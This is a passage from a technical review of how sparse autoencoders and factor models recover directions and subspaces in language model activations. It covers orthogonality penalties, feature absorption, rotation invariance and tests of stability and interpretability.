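Reaching the limit also does not determine the directions, because any dictionary with DDᵀ = (n/d)I reaches it. That equation imposes about 2.7 million conditions on a dictionary with 151 million free parameters.

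The average is even less informative under the atomic inner product of Hu and colleagues, which amounts to whitening the dictionary. If the columns of the whitened dictionary have equal lengths, it meets the Welch bound exactly, whatever the original directions were.

### What sparsity determines

Sparsity can fix axes that a Gaussian factor model leaves free. Suppose some tokens contain only the French factor and others only the legal factor. The first group lies along (1, 0) and the second along (0.5, 0.87). With those two directions, every such token needs one coefficient. With any orthogonal pair, at least one of the groups needs two. Sparsity therefore favours the true directions, which are 60 degrees apart. An orthogonality penalty would pull the learned directions away from these, by an amount that depends on the penalty's weight.

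Near-orthogonality does help with one part of the problem. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, restate a theorem from signal processing about a known dictionary whose largest absolute cosine is μ. If an activation is a combination of K directions, with

K < ½(1 + 1/μ),

then no other combination of K or fewer directions gives the same activation. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* makes a related case: the 2025 paper reports the argument that an activation has infinitely many decompositions, so an autoencoder without near-orthogonal directions may miss the true features.

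However, the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Even if every cosine were at Welch's limit of 0.0205, it would cover only 24 active directions. Among 65,536 random directions, the largest cosine is about 0.13, which reduces the number covered to 4. Autoencoders in the studies below often use 70 active directions. The theorem describes the worst case, so most combinations of 70 directions may still be recoverable, but it doesn't guarantee this. It also assumes the dictionary is known, but in practice training has to find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed that separate runs agree on only some of their directions.

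### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also favour the wrong directions. In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding in cases that a more specific feature covers. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words starting with E that is active on all of them except "elephant".

A small calculation shows why this happens. Let p be the direction for "starts with E" and c a perpendicular direction for whatever is specific to elephants, and let the activation at "elephant" be 3p + 4c. With separate directions, the autoencoder needs coefficients of 3 and 4, which total 7. If it replaces c with 0.6p + 0.8c, it needs only one coefficient, of 5, and the other E words can still use p. Penalising the size of the coefficients and limiting their number both favour the dictionary with the combined direction. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026)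 prove a general version of this for two features.

Partial absorption is a different matter. If zₚ and z꜀ are the strengths of the two features, then for any number a,

zₚp + z꜀c = (zₚ − a·z꜀)p + z꜀(c + a·p).

For "elephant", both coefficients stay positive as long as a is below 0.75. A rule that only counts active directions gives the same count for all these versions, because the word "elephant" never occurs without its first letter. This is the same kind of freedom as rotation in a factor model, and an orthogonality penalty removes it by setting a = 0. That value is a convention, since other values fit the data equally well, but it is useful because it keeps the general feature active on "elephant".

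So the penalty should help when one feature occurs only together with another, and do harm when two overlapping features also occur separately, as French and legal text do.

A related fault is feature composition, in which an autoencoder merges independent features such as "red" and "square" into a single feature for red squares. The forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* had already argued that penalising the size of the coefficients may lead an autoencoder to learn common combinations of features instead of the individual features.

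### OrtSAE

Korznikov and colleagues designed OrtSAE to reduce both faults. At each training step, their method divides the 65,536 directions at random into eight chunks of 8,192. Within its chunk, each direction i contributes the square of its largest cosine:

(maxⱼ cos(i, j))².

The loss includes the average of these squares with a weight of 0.25. Using the largest cosine avoids the problem with the average, because the penalty falls on close neighbours rather than on billions of tiny overlaps. A given pair shares a chunk in about one step out of eight, so the penalty acts on it repeatedly. Computing the penalty only every fifth step worked about as well and added 4 to 11 percent to training time.

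The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 70 active features per token. The baseline, BatchTopK, keeps the largest coefficients across a batch of tokens, and OrtSAE adds the orthogonality penalty to this baseline. OrtSAE reduced the absorption rate by 0.17, or 65 percent, and the composition rate by 0.06, or 15 percent. The table shows the results at layer 20 of two models. It also covers the Matryoshka autoencoder, which has no orthogonality penalty but trains each nested part of its dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own.

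| Model and autoencoder | Variance explained | Average cosine to nearest neighbour | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |
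| Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |

For comparison, 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have an average nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.09. OrtSAE's average is close to this, so the penalty removed many close neighbours, and OrtSAE still explains almost as much variance as the baseline.

The fall in absorption is the strongest result, because the test does not measure angles. It checks whether features for a word's first letter fail to activate on words where they should. The composition score is less independent of the penalty. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) introduced the underlying method in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using a second, smaller autoencoder to reconstruct the directions of the first. They found that many directions decompose into others, often in interpretable ways. Directions that are nearly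 at right angles have less in common for a small dictionary to exploit, so the penalty would probably improve this score whether or not the directions mean anything.

The same caution applies to the claim that OrtSAE finds more distinct features. Korznikov and colleagues called a feature unique if its cosine with every feature in the other dictionary was below 0.2. They found that 9 percent of OrtSAE's features were unique, compared with 1.5 percent of BatchTopK's, but this count does not show whether the unique features are discoveries or noise.

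Individual examples are more encouraging. One BatchTopK feature was active only on the word "Queen", and its direction was close to a sum of two OrtSAE features, one for the word and one for titles and royalty in general. We would expect this if the BatchTopK feature had absorbed the general concept.

To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 1,000 features, then predict from each description whether the feature would be active on new text. OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka scored about the same at every level of sparsity. They also did equally well on RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, can be changed without changing others. OrtSAE was better than BatchTopK at removing unwanted associations, such as gender from a classifier of professions, but Matryoshka was better still. Matryoshka also had by far the lowest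 absorption, though it explained less variance, so orthogonality is one way to reduce absorption but not necessarily the best.

### A hierarchical autoencoder that did not need its penalty

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the relation between a general feature and its special cases into the autoencoder's structure. Each top-level feature, such as "dog", has its own small autoencoder for special cases, such as breeds. This small autoencoder runs only when the top-level feature is active, so the general feature cannot switch off while a specific one is active.

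They also added a bi-orthogonality penalty, motivated by the causal inner product, on the products between one top-level feature's encoder vector and another's decoder direction. This condition is looser than orthogonality between directions. The French and legal directions satisfy it exactly even though they are 60 degrees apart, if the encoder uses the two probes from the earlier example.

Muchane and colleagues tested whether the penalty mattered by training versions with and without it on 186,032 of Gemma 2 2B's token output vectors, then examining the features for words such as "Queen" and "Chicago". They concluded that it did not seem necessary for interpretability or hierarchy. The comparison was qualitative, with no scores, and used output vectors instead of activations. Still, output vectors are a good place to look for a benefit, because it is easy to see which words a feature groups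 together.

The penalty stayed in the final version because it reduced the number of features that are never active. In this study, whitening the output vectors first, which changes the inner product, mattered far more than the penalty. Without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning.

### When related concepts really overlap

The main objection to orthogonality penalties is that a network may represent related concepts along overlapping directions, and making those directions orthogonal would misrepresent the network. For example, if the days of the week lie evenly around a circle, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.62. An orthogonality penalty would discourage this arrangement.

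*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes a weaker condition, conditional orthogonality. Directions from different levels of a hierarchy must be orthogonal, but directions within a level can be at any angle to each other. For example, "dog" would be orthogonal to the directions that distinguish breeds, while "corgi" and "greyhound" could be 60 degrees apart.

The paper pairs this condition with an encoder based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects the direction with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Suppose an activation is three units of "dog" plus one of "corgi", with the breeds arranged as above. Taking inner products with all the directions at once would give 3 for "dog", 1 for "corgi" and a false 0.5 for "greyhound". Matching pursuit selects "dog" first, which leaves one unit of "corgi",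 and then selects "corgi", which leaves nothing for "greyhound".

After each step of matching pursuit, the remainder is orthogonal to the direction just chosen. This encourages successive choices to be orthogonal without forcing the whole dictionary to be. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that, on artificial data with a known hierarchy, only the matching-pursuit autoencoder recovered both the overlap within levels and the separation between them. Its tests on real networks used vision and vision-language models, so the benefit for text is uncertain.

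The evidence that language models separate levels in this way is also disputed. It comes partly from later work by Park and co-authors on output vectors, but Golechha and colleagues found the same geometry in random vectors after whitening. Whether "corgi" and "dog" are orthogonal also depends on which vector we call "corgi". Muchane and colleagues describe the full "corgi" vector as the "dog" vector plus a part specific to corgis. Even if that part is orthogonal to "dog", the full vector is not.

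Other researchers have kept the penalty but made it more selective. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, as in the composition test, but does this while the first is still training. The penalty applies to directions in the first autoencoder that the second can easily rebuild from a few shared parts. Two directions can therefore overlap without much penalty if they do not fit a wider pattern.

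On layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 features, the orthogonality penalty raised the average interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, but only 51.6 percent of matched features scored higher than their counterparts. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3 percent. One feature for the word "too" split into one for excess ("too hot") and one for addition ("me too").

Levinson also reports that the correlation in when features were active fell by 7.5 percent from a baseline of 0.00227. However, four other autoencoders trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215, and the reduction from that average would be only about 2 percent if Levinson measured them in the same way. The strongest penalty raised the correlation by 3 to 4 percent and the reconstruction error by 13 to 20 percent. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even where their shared geometry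 was genuine.

Jin and colleagues object that OrtSAE acts on the directions, while absorption is a fault in when features are active. Their method, cross-sample consistency, looks at a whole batch of tokens. For each feature, it takes the square root of the summed squares of its coefficients over the batch. Suppose a batch contains "elephant" and 100 other words starting with E, with the strengths used above. The two dictionaries compare as follows:

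| Dictionary | Sum of all coefficients | Sum of the two batch measures |
|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | 307 | 34.1 |
| "Elephant" absorbs the first letter | 305 | 35.0 |

Ordinary sparsity favors absorption, while the batch measure favors separate directions unless the general feature is rarely active on its own, in which case it also favors absorption. Jin and colleagues found that the general feature was active alone often enough to favor separate directions in 88.1 percent of 4,555 absorbed pairs from trained autoencoders.

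Their penalty multiplies the batch measure by the squared cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour. It still pushes directions apart, most strongly for features with large or frequent activations, so rare features can settle before the penalty becomes strong. On Gemma-2-2B, it reduced absorption more than OrtSAE did, without harming reconstruction, and results were consistent across five random starts. Matryoshka again had the lowest absorption and the worst reconstruction.

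As with OrtSAE, interpretability scores did not change significantly. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned, so making the penalty more selective reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### The case for isolated interventions

People who want to control a network have a different reason to prefer orthogonal directions. If two directions overlap, moving an activation along one also changes what a later layer reads along the other. Miller and colleagues argue that changing one feature should not affect the others, and that it is worth training a network to make this possible.

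Their theorem assumes that the network measures each feature by taking the inner product with that feature's direction. Raising feature j by δ then changes the measurement of feature k by δ times the cosine between their directions. The total squared change in the other n − 1 measurements, averaged over the choice of j, is δ²(n − 1) times the average squared cosine. The theorem uses this quantity to bound the output error.

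Welch's bound implies that the total disturbance for 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions is at least 27.4δ², compared with 28.4δ² for random directions. No penalty, however strong, can therefore make the theorem's limit on the output error small. But the disturbance to most individual features is only about 2 percent of δ, and an encoder that keeps only the largest coefficients would usually discard it. Close neighbours are the main danger, because a push of 200 along one direction would register as 70 on a neighbour with a cosine of 0.35, compared with about 4 on a typical random direction.

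The assumption about measurement also matters, because separate probes, like those for the French and legal factors, can read linearly independent directions without interference.

For the experiment, Miller and colleagues started from a trained autoencoder with 65,536 features, of which 20 could be active at once. They trained it further on mathematics problems with the loss

‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ + wP,

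where x̂ is the reconstruction and P is the sum of squared inner products from the factor model. To save computation, each step used 1,024 randomly chosen features. They tried weights w of 0, 0.000001, 0.00001 and 0.0001.

They then fixed the directions, inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, and retrained the language model with it in place. All information passing that point had to go through the autoencoder. They retrained the version without a penalty in the same way, so the comparison is fair. Accuracy on school-level mathematics problems did not differ significantly between the four penalty weights.

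The main test swapped one man's name for another inside the network. Miller and colleagues found 12 features for men's names and chose 30 problems about men. Whenever the feature for the original name was active, they turned it off and added another name's feature with a strength of 200. Testing every ordered pair of names on every problem took 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 swaps. The new name appeared in the solution 74.9 percent of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2 percent without a penalty. Mathematical accuracy after the swap was about the same.

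In another example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums. The model wrote a solution about Aquaman and still got the right answer.

Two other measures show how much the swaps disturbed everything else. The first is the share of the original solution that reappears, in order, after the swap (higher is better). The second is the difference between the features used before and after the swap (lower is better).

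| Penalty weight | Solution preserved | Change in features used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty did slightly better than no penalty, but both middle weights did worse. Overlap fell at every step, so if less overlap steadily reduced interference, these measures should have improved at every step too. The reported error ranges do not settle whether it does, because they treat the 3,960 swaps as independent when all of them come from 12 names, 30 problems and one trained autoencoder per weight.

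The strongest penalty also did better on other concepts, though not consistently. When Miller and colleagues swapped animals, the new animal appeared 93.4 percent of the time with the strongest penalty and 90.6 percent without one, while mathematical accuracy rose from 62.8 percent without a penalty to 72.5 percent with the strongest. When they swapped locations, the new location rarely appeared in the solution under any penalty, probably because solutions seldom need to mention it. On a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, the new name again appeared more often as the penalty grew.

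The penalty made no significant difference to interpretability. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a description of each feature and then tried to pick the matching passage out of five. It succeeded 37 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The strongest penalty left only about two thirds as many features in use. Having fewer features may itself have made the swaps cleaner, which would weaken the case that orthogonality was the cause.

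Miller and colleagues retrained the language model around the fixed directions, so their results show that a model can learn to work with directions that overlap less, but not that the original Gemma used such directions. This matters a great deal to someone trying to explain an existing model, because retraining changes that model, though it may not matter to someone building a model that is easier to control.

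The name swaps are also an easy case for isolation. As Miller and colleagues point out, a problem's answer does not depend on whether its subject is Mike or Jason. One name also does not imply another. Other concepts are connected, so a change to one should affect the rest. Making a text about a corgi should also make it about a dog, and a model that left "dog" unchanged would reflect the meaning of the words less faithfully.

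## Reporting subspaces when the axes are not determined

Every way of fixing the axes adds an assumption, for instance that the directions are orthogonal or that the factors are non-Gaussian. An analyst who trusts none of these assumptions can still report the subspace that the columns of Λ span, the factor variance along each line in it, and the factors' joint contribution to each activation. All three are the same for every rotation Q. They suit concepts that occupy several dimensions, such as the days of the week, but they don't determine which direction to move along to change a single concept.

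### Quantities that every rotation leaves unchanged

The matrix that projects an activation onto the span of Λ is

P = Λ(ΛᵀΛ)⁻¹Λᵀ.

Replacing Λ by ΛQ gives

ΛQ(QᵀΛᵀΛQ)⁻¹QᵀΛᵀ = ΛQQᵀ(ΛᵀΛ)⁻¹QQᵀΛᵀ = P.

The same cancellation occurs if any invertible matrix replaces Q, so P is also safe to report when the factors may be correlated. P shows the subspace in which the factors act, and ΛΛᵀ also shows how strongly they act there.

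For a single input, the total effect of the factors is Λẑ, where ẑ is the best linear prediction of the factor values. A rotation Q changes Λ to ΛQ and ẑ to Qᵀẑ, so the total effect stays the same, since ΛQQᵀẑ = Λẑ. Distances between the factor values of different inputs also stay the same, so each input keeps its nearest neighbours.

Sometimes the data determine only some of the axes. If factor 1 has far more variance than factors 2 and 3, and those two have nearly equal variance, an analyst can report λ₁ separately and treat the other two as a block. The block contributes λ₂ẑ₂ + λ₃ẑ₃ to an activation and λ₂λ₂ᵀ + λ₃λ₃ᵀ to the covariance. Rotating the two axes within their plane changes neither sum. The growth difference between boys and girls in the Cebu study was also a total that rotation does not change.

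An intervention can also work without a choice of axes within the subspace. Changing an activation x to x − Px + Px′, where P projects onto the subspace, replaces the subspace component of x with that of x′, the activation from another input.

### Two fits with the same subspace

The two loading matrices for the four school tests are a simple example. Take a student who is two standard deviations above average in vocabulary, one above in reading and geometry, and average in algebra. The two fits describe this student as follows:

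| | Λ | ΛQ |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 1.61 (verbal ability) | 1.34 (general ability) |
| Factor 2 | 0.28 (mathematical ability) | −0.94 (leaning towards mathematics) |
| Total effect on vocabulary | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Total effect on reading | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Total effect on algebra | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Total effect on geometry | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Principal angles show whether two fits share a subspace. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the principal angles. The first angle is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used.

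For the four tests, the columns of Λ and ΛQ are already orthonormal, and U₁ᵀU₂ is Q. Both singular values of Q are 1, so both principal angles are zero. A column-by-column comparison would make the fits look different, because every column of one is 45 degrees from the nearest column of the other. If a third fit had the same verbal factor but a second factor that affected only algebra, its principal angles with the first fit would be 0 and 37 degrees, so the two subspaces would differ.

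Reporting only the smallest angle would hide that difference. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) uses the smallest angle to compare how image networks represent two quantities, which is enough to test whether any direction in one subspace lies close to the other subspace. An analyst testing whether two fits agree needs all the angles or their average squared cosine, which is 1 for the first two fits and 0.82 for the first and third.

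The average squared cosine also needs a baseline. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, its expected value is k/d. Ten-dimensional subspaces of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream would score 0.004 by chance, but subspaces with 60 percent of the space's dimensions would score 0.60. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives a baseline for autoencoder features that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. The subspaces spanned by these features formed separate groups for early, middle and late layers, while the baseline subspaces, from 100 randomly chosen, less active features, had median principal angles near 90 degrees.

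### Unstable directions in a stable subspace

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders agree on subspaces even where they disagree on directions. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different starting values. About 52 percent of features had a close match in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent had one in at most 5 percent of them. Yet the subspace spanned by the leading directions of one run's unstable features also described the unstable features of other runs well.

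Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the subspaces they spanned were similar across runs.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. Its unstable features had an effective dimension of around 60 percent of the whole space's dimension, so much of the overlap between runs could be due to chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their results do not prove every unstable feature arises this way.

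Grouping directions does not always restore agreement. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared groups of features between autoencoders trained on a model of protein structure. The average squared cosine was 0.13 for a set of protein motifs and 0.36 for single amino acids matched in the same way.

### The mixture of factor analysers

Shafran and colleagues chose subspaces as their unit from the start. In their mixture of factor analysers, an activation belongs to region r with probability πᵣ, and within that region

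x = μᵣ + Λᵣz + ε, with z ~ N(0, I) and ε ~ N(0, Ψ).

The centroid μᵣ is the average activation in region r, and Λᵣ has ten columns. All regions share the noise covariance Ψ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an activation x came from region r is πᵣ times the region's density at x, divided by the sum of the same product over all regions.

Each region's axes can rotate independently of those in other regions, so with 32,000 regions and 45 free angles in each, the fit leaves 1.44 million angles undetermined. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat each region's subspace, rather than a single loading, as the meaningful object.

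Twelve mixtures, each with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, were trained on activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions are broad, such as one for film genres, and others are narrow, such as one for the word "National". Using the centroids alone would raise the reconstruction error by 30 to 50 percent, so the local subspaces capture real variation.

Principal axes would probably not solve the problem here. The 100 million training activations are split among 32,000 regions, so each region has only about 3,100 on average. With that few, Szwagier and Pennec's criterion requires neighbouring variances to differ by about 13 percent for their axes to be distinguished.

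To interpret a region's subspace as a whole, graduate students compared an activation with its ten nearest and ten farthest neighbours in the factor space. They counted its position as interpretable if the activation and its nearest neighbours shared a concept that was weak or absent in the farthest ones. Rotating the factors does not change these distances, so it does not affect the test. Measured by length, 96 percent of the mixture's contributions to an activation were interpretable, against 29 percent for public sparse autoencoders. The comparison is uneven because the mixture adds only two vectors, the centroid and the local offset, while an autoencoder adds many. The test also differed, since a language model judged whether each autoencoder feature's existing description suited the context.

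### Localisation and steering

A localisation benchmark tests whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. The variable is a city's continent, country or language in RAVEL, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice task. The table gives accuracy in percent at each method's best layer. Masking uses supervision to learn which components of an activation to swap between inputs, and distributed alignment search (DAS) uses it to learn a subspace to swap.

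| Model and task | Principal components | Autoencoder | Mixture | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
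| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the autoencoders on all eight tasks and beat masking on five, but it beat DAS only on continents. For this benchmark, Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures of 25 to 250 regions on its training texts and reported results from the best settings. That probably gave the mixtures an advantage over the large general-purpose autoencoders.

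The rotation problem also affects these scores, because the learned mask that determined which of the mixture's components to swap could select individual factor coordinates. A different rotation would have produced different coordinates, which might have changed the score. Requiring the mask to include or exclude a region's whole subspace would remove that dependence.

Two ablations help show which parts of the mixture mattered. Using only the centroids left Gemma's RAVEL scores almost unchanged but cut its multiple-choice score from 80 to 39 percent. A single factor model of the same rank matched the mixture on RAVEL but scored about 35 percent on multiple choice. Shafran and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need local regions. But principal components also lack regions and scored 77.9 and 74.3 percent, so the single model's low rank may be the better explanation.

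Makelov and co-authors argued in 2023 that swapping subspaces, as methods such as DAS do, can produce "interpretability illusions", in which the swap changes behaviour through a route the network doesn't normally use. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) responds that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and attributes Makelov and co-authors' practical examples to how they trained and evaluated the method.

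To test steering, Shafran and colleagues moved activations part of the way towards a centroid and had GPT-4o-mini score the resulting text for fluency and for the intended concept. The median combined score was about twice that of the autoencoders on Gemma and a third higher on Llama, except at one Llama layer. Prompting and a supervised steering method scored higher still. Steering towards a centroid doesn't require choosing a rotation, so these results support the division into regions but don't test the loadings.

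### Why arbitrary axes still receive labels

Shafran and colleagues' labellers saw the 12 most extreme texts at each end of a loading. They rarely answered "no pattern", which seems to conflict with treating the subspace as the unit.

The film region suggests why even arbitrary axes are easy to label. Suppose one factor separates fantasy from other genres and another separates television from other media. The top texts on the fantasy axis are about fantasy, those on the diagonal between fantasy and television are about fantasy series, and those on the diagonal between fantasy and other media are about fantasy outside television, such as novels. A labeller could name all three directions, and under the Gaussian model the top scores are equally extreme in every direction. If the factors were very sparse, the top texts on a diagonal would mostly be strong on only one factor and would look like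 two unrelated groups.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured this effect in an older language model. Two annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets had been chosen for their high scores:

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores on a neuron | 25 | 80 percent |
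| Highest scores on a random direction | 33 | 82 percent |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14 percent |

They attribute the patterns partly to the model placing similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood. The patterns also changed with the source of the text. One neuron responded most strongly to questions about song meanings in text from Quora and to historical events in text from Wikipedia. The samples are too small to rule out a true difference of 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions.

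*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) found that images with the highest scores on a random direction looked as alike as those with the highest scores on a single unit. *Network Dissection* (2017) used a stricter test, which rotated an image network's units at random and counted how many distinct concepts from a fixed list matched a rotated unit. But *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) reports that rotation made the representation less interpretable by this measure.

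Labelling a direction therefore shows that the texts at its ends have something in common, but not that the direction is privileged over its neighbours. Even the category of the label was uncertain for Shafran and colleagues' loadings. Pairs of graduate students classified the patterns in 58 of them as semantic, syntactic or absent, with an average kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

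The same kind of random rotation would measure how much the fitted axes add. An analyst would draw a random Q for each region, replace Λᵣ with ΛᵣQ, collect the extreme texts again and mix them with the originals before labelling. The likelihood, regions and reconstructions would stay the same, so any difference in the labels would come from the axes. A difference is possible because a training algorithm such as Adam can favour some axes even when the likelihood does not. An 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the share of axes labelled from 90 to 80 percent would require about 200 fitted axes and 200 rotated ones.

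The labellers should also see random sets of texts from the same regions. Any dozen texts from the "National" region share that word, so a labeller could find a pattern that doesn't depend on the loading.

### Concepts that need more than one dimension

For some concepts, a subspace is the right unit even when the data could determine axes. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could form a reducible feature, but a circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate restricts the other however the axes are rotated.

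A multivariate Gaussian is always reducible, since some rotation makes its coordinates independent. So a region with ten Gaussian factors is not evidence of a ten-dimensional concept, because it could equally contain ten separate concepts whose axes the model does not determine.

Engels and colleagues found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used these circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. Varying the position within the plane indicated that Mistral determines the day from the angle. Rotating the plane's axes would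 shift every angle by the same amount, so neither axis needs a meaning of its own. But they found few other interpretable examples, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

Other continuous concepts also seem to follow curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving Llama-3.1-8B's activations between the average positions for neighbouring values of concepts such as temperature changed the output smoothly. Pushing along a single autoencoder direction can instead take the activation off the curve.

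Covering such a concept with single directions is wasteful. Approximating every point on a circle to within 10 percent of its radius takes 16 directions if only one may be active at a time, but only two if both may be active. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this result and build an autoencoder that switches whole groups of directions on and off. One group held the complete circle of months. The autoencoder also reduced feature absorption, but its reconstructions were somewhat less accurate. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, do not settle how often ordinary autoencoders waste directions this way on real activations.

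A well-estimated subspace can still be misleading. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined subspaces estimated from the differences between languages. After the researchers removed them, a linear classifier could still identify the language. A subspace's prominence also did not predict how much changing it would affect behaviour.

### Why a subspace is not enough

People usually want to name or change one concept at a time. Moving an activation within a region means adding Λᵣv for some vector v, but the subspace does not determine which v makes a film more frightening without making it more violent. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) fits a subspace but still chooses one direction to add. A single direction also captures some concepts best. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026), one direction separated literal from figurative uses of words well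 in later layers, and using a larger subspace made the separation worse.

Only 0.057 percent of directions in a ten-dimensional space lie within 30 degrees of a given axis. If a concept occupies one line in a region's factor space and the axes are rotated at random, the chance that any of the ten axes lies within 30 degrees of that line is about 0.6 percent. Searching without axes would be laborious, because it would take more than 1,700 candidate directions per region to have one within 30 degrees of every line.

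An analyst who knows the concept can avoid this search. They can subtract the average activation for other films from the average for horror films, then project the difference with P. This gives one direction in the subspace, which is the same for every Q. The method requires labelled examples, so it only works for concepts someone has thought to look for. Discovering other concepts still requires an assumption that singles out some axes, such as sparsity or different timescales.

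## Testing whether the directions are stable and interpretable

Any of these assumptions will produce a set of axes, whether or not it is true of the network. An analyst can test the axes in five steps:

| Step | What the analyst does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refit | Fits the model again with new random seeds and new documents | The subspace or the quality of fit changes |
| 2. Match | Pairs the directions of two fits, allowing only changes of order and sign | The paired directions agree no better than random axes in the same subspace would |
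| 3. Rotate | Runs steps 4 and 5 on random rotations of the axes as well | The fitted axes score no better than the rotated ones |
| 4. Predict | Uses each direction's label to predict its values on unseen text | The labels do no better than chance, or than labels from an untrained network |
| 5. Intervene | Moves activations along each direction and measures all the changes | Nothing happens, or the side effects are as large as the intended effect |

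Steps 1 and 2 test whether the directions are identifiable, and steps 4 and 5 test whether they are interpretable.

### Refitting with new seeds and new documents

Principal axes computed by a singular value decomposition do not depend on a seed, so testing whether two variances are too close to separate requires data from new documents. A sparse autoencoder's directions can change with the seed even when the data stay the same, because the seed changes where training starts and the training objective has many local optima.

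Each refit in a stability test needs its own random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind started every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. Other researchers had found good matches between autoencoders from neighbouring layers of the collection, and the shared seed probably explains part of why they matched so well.

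*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) used distributed alignment search to learn a single direction for one variable in a number-comparison task, then learned it again from a second starting point. For two-digit numbers, the two directions had an absolute cosine of 0.99, and interventions along either one had the predicted effect in 94 percent of held-out cases. For three-digit numbers, the cosine was only 0.82, an angle of 35 degrees, but interventions along the two directions still worked in 86 and 80 percent of cases, so a successful intervention does not show that the direction is unique.

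### Matching by order and sign

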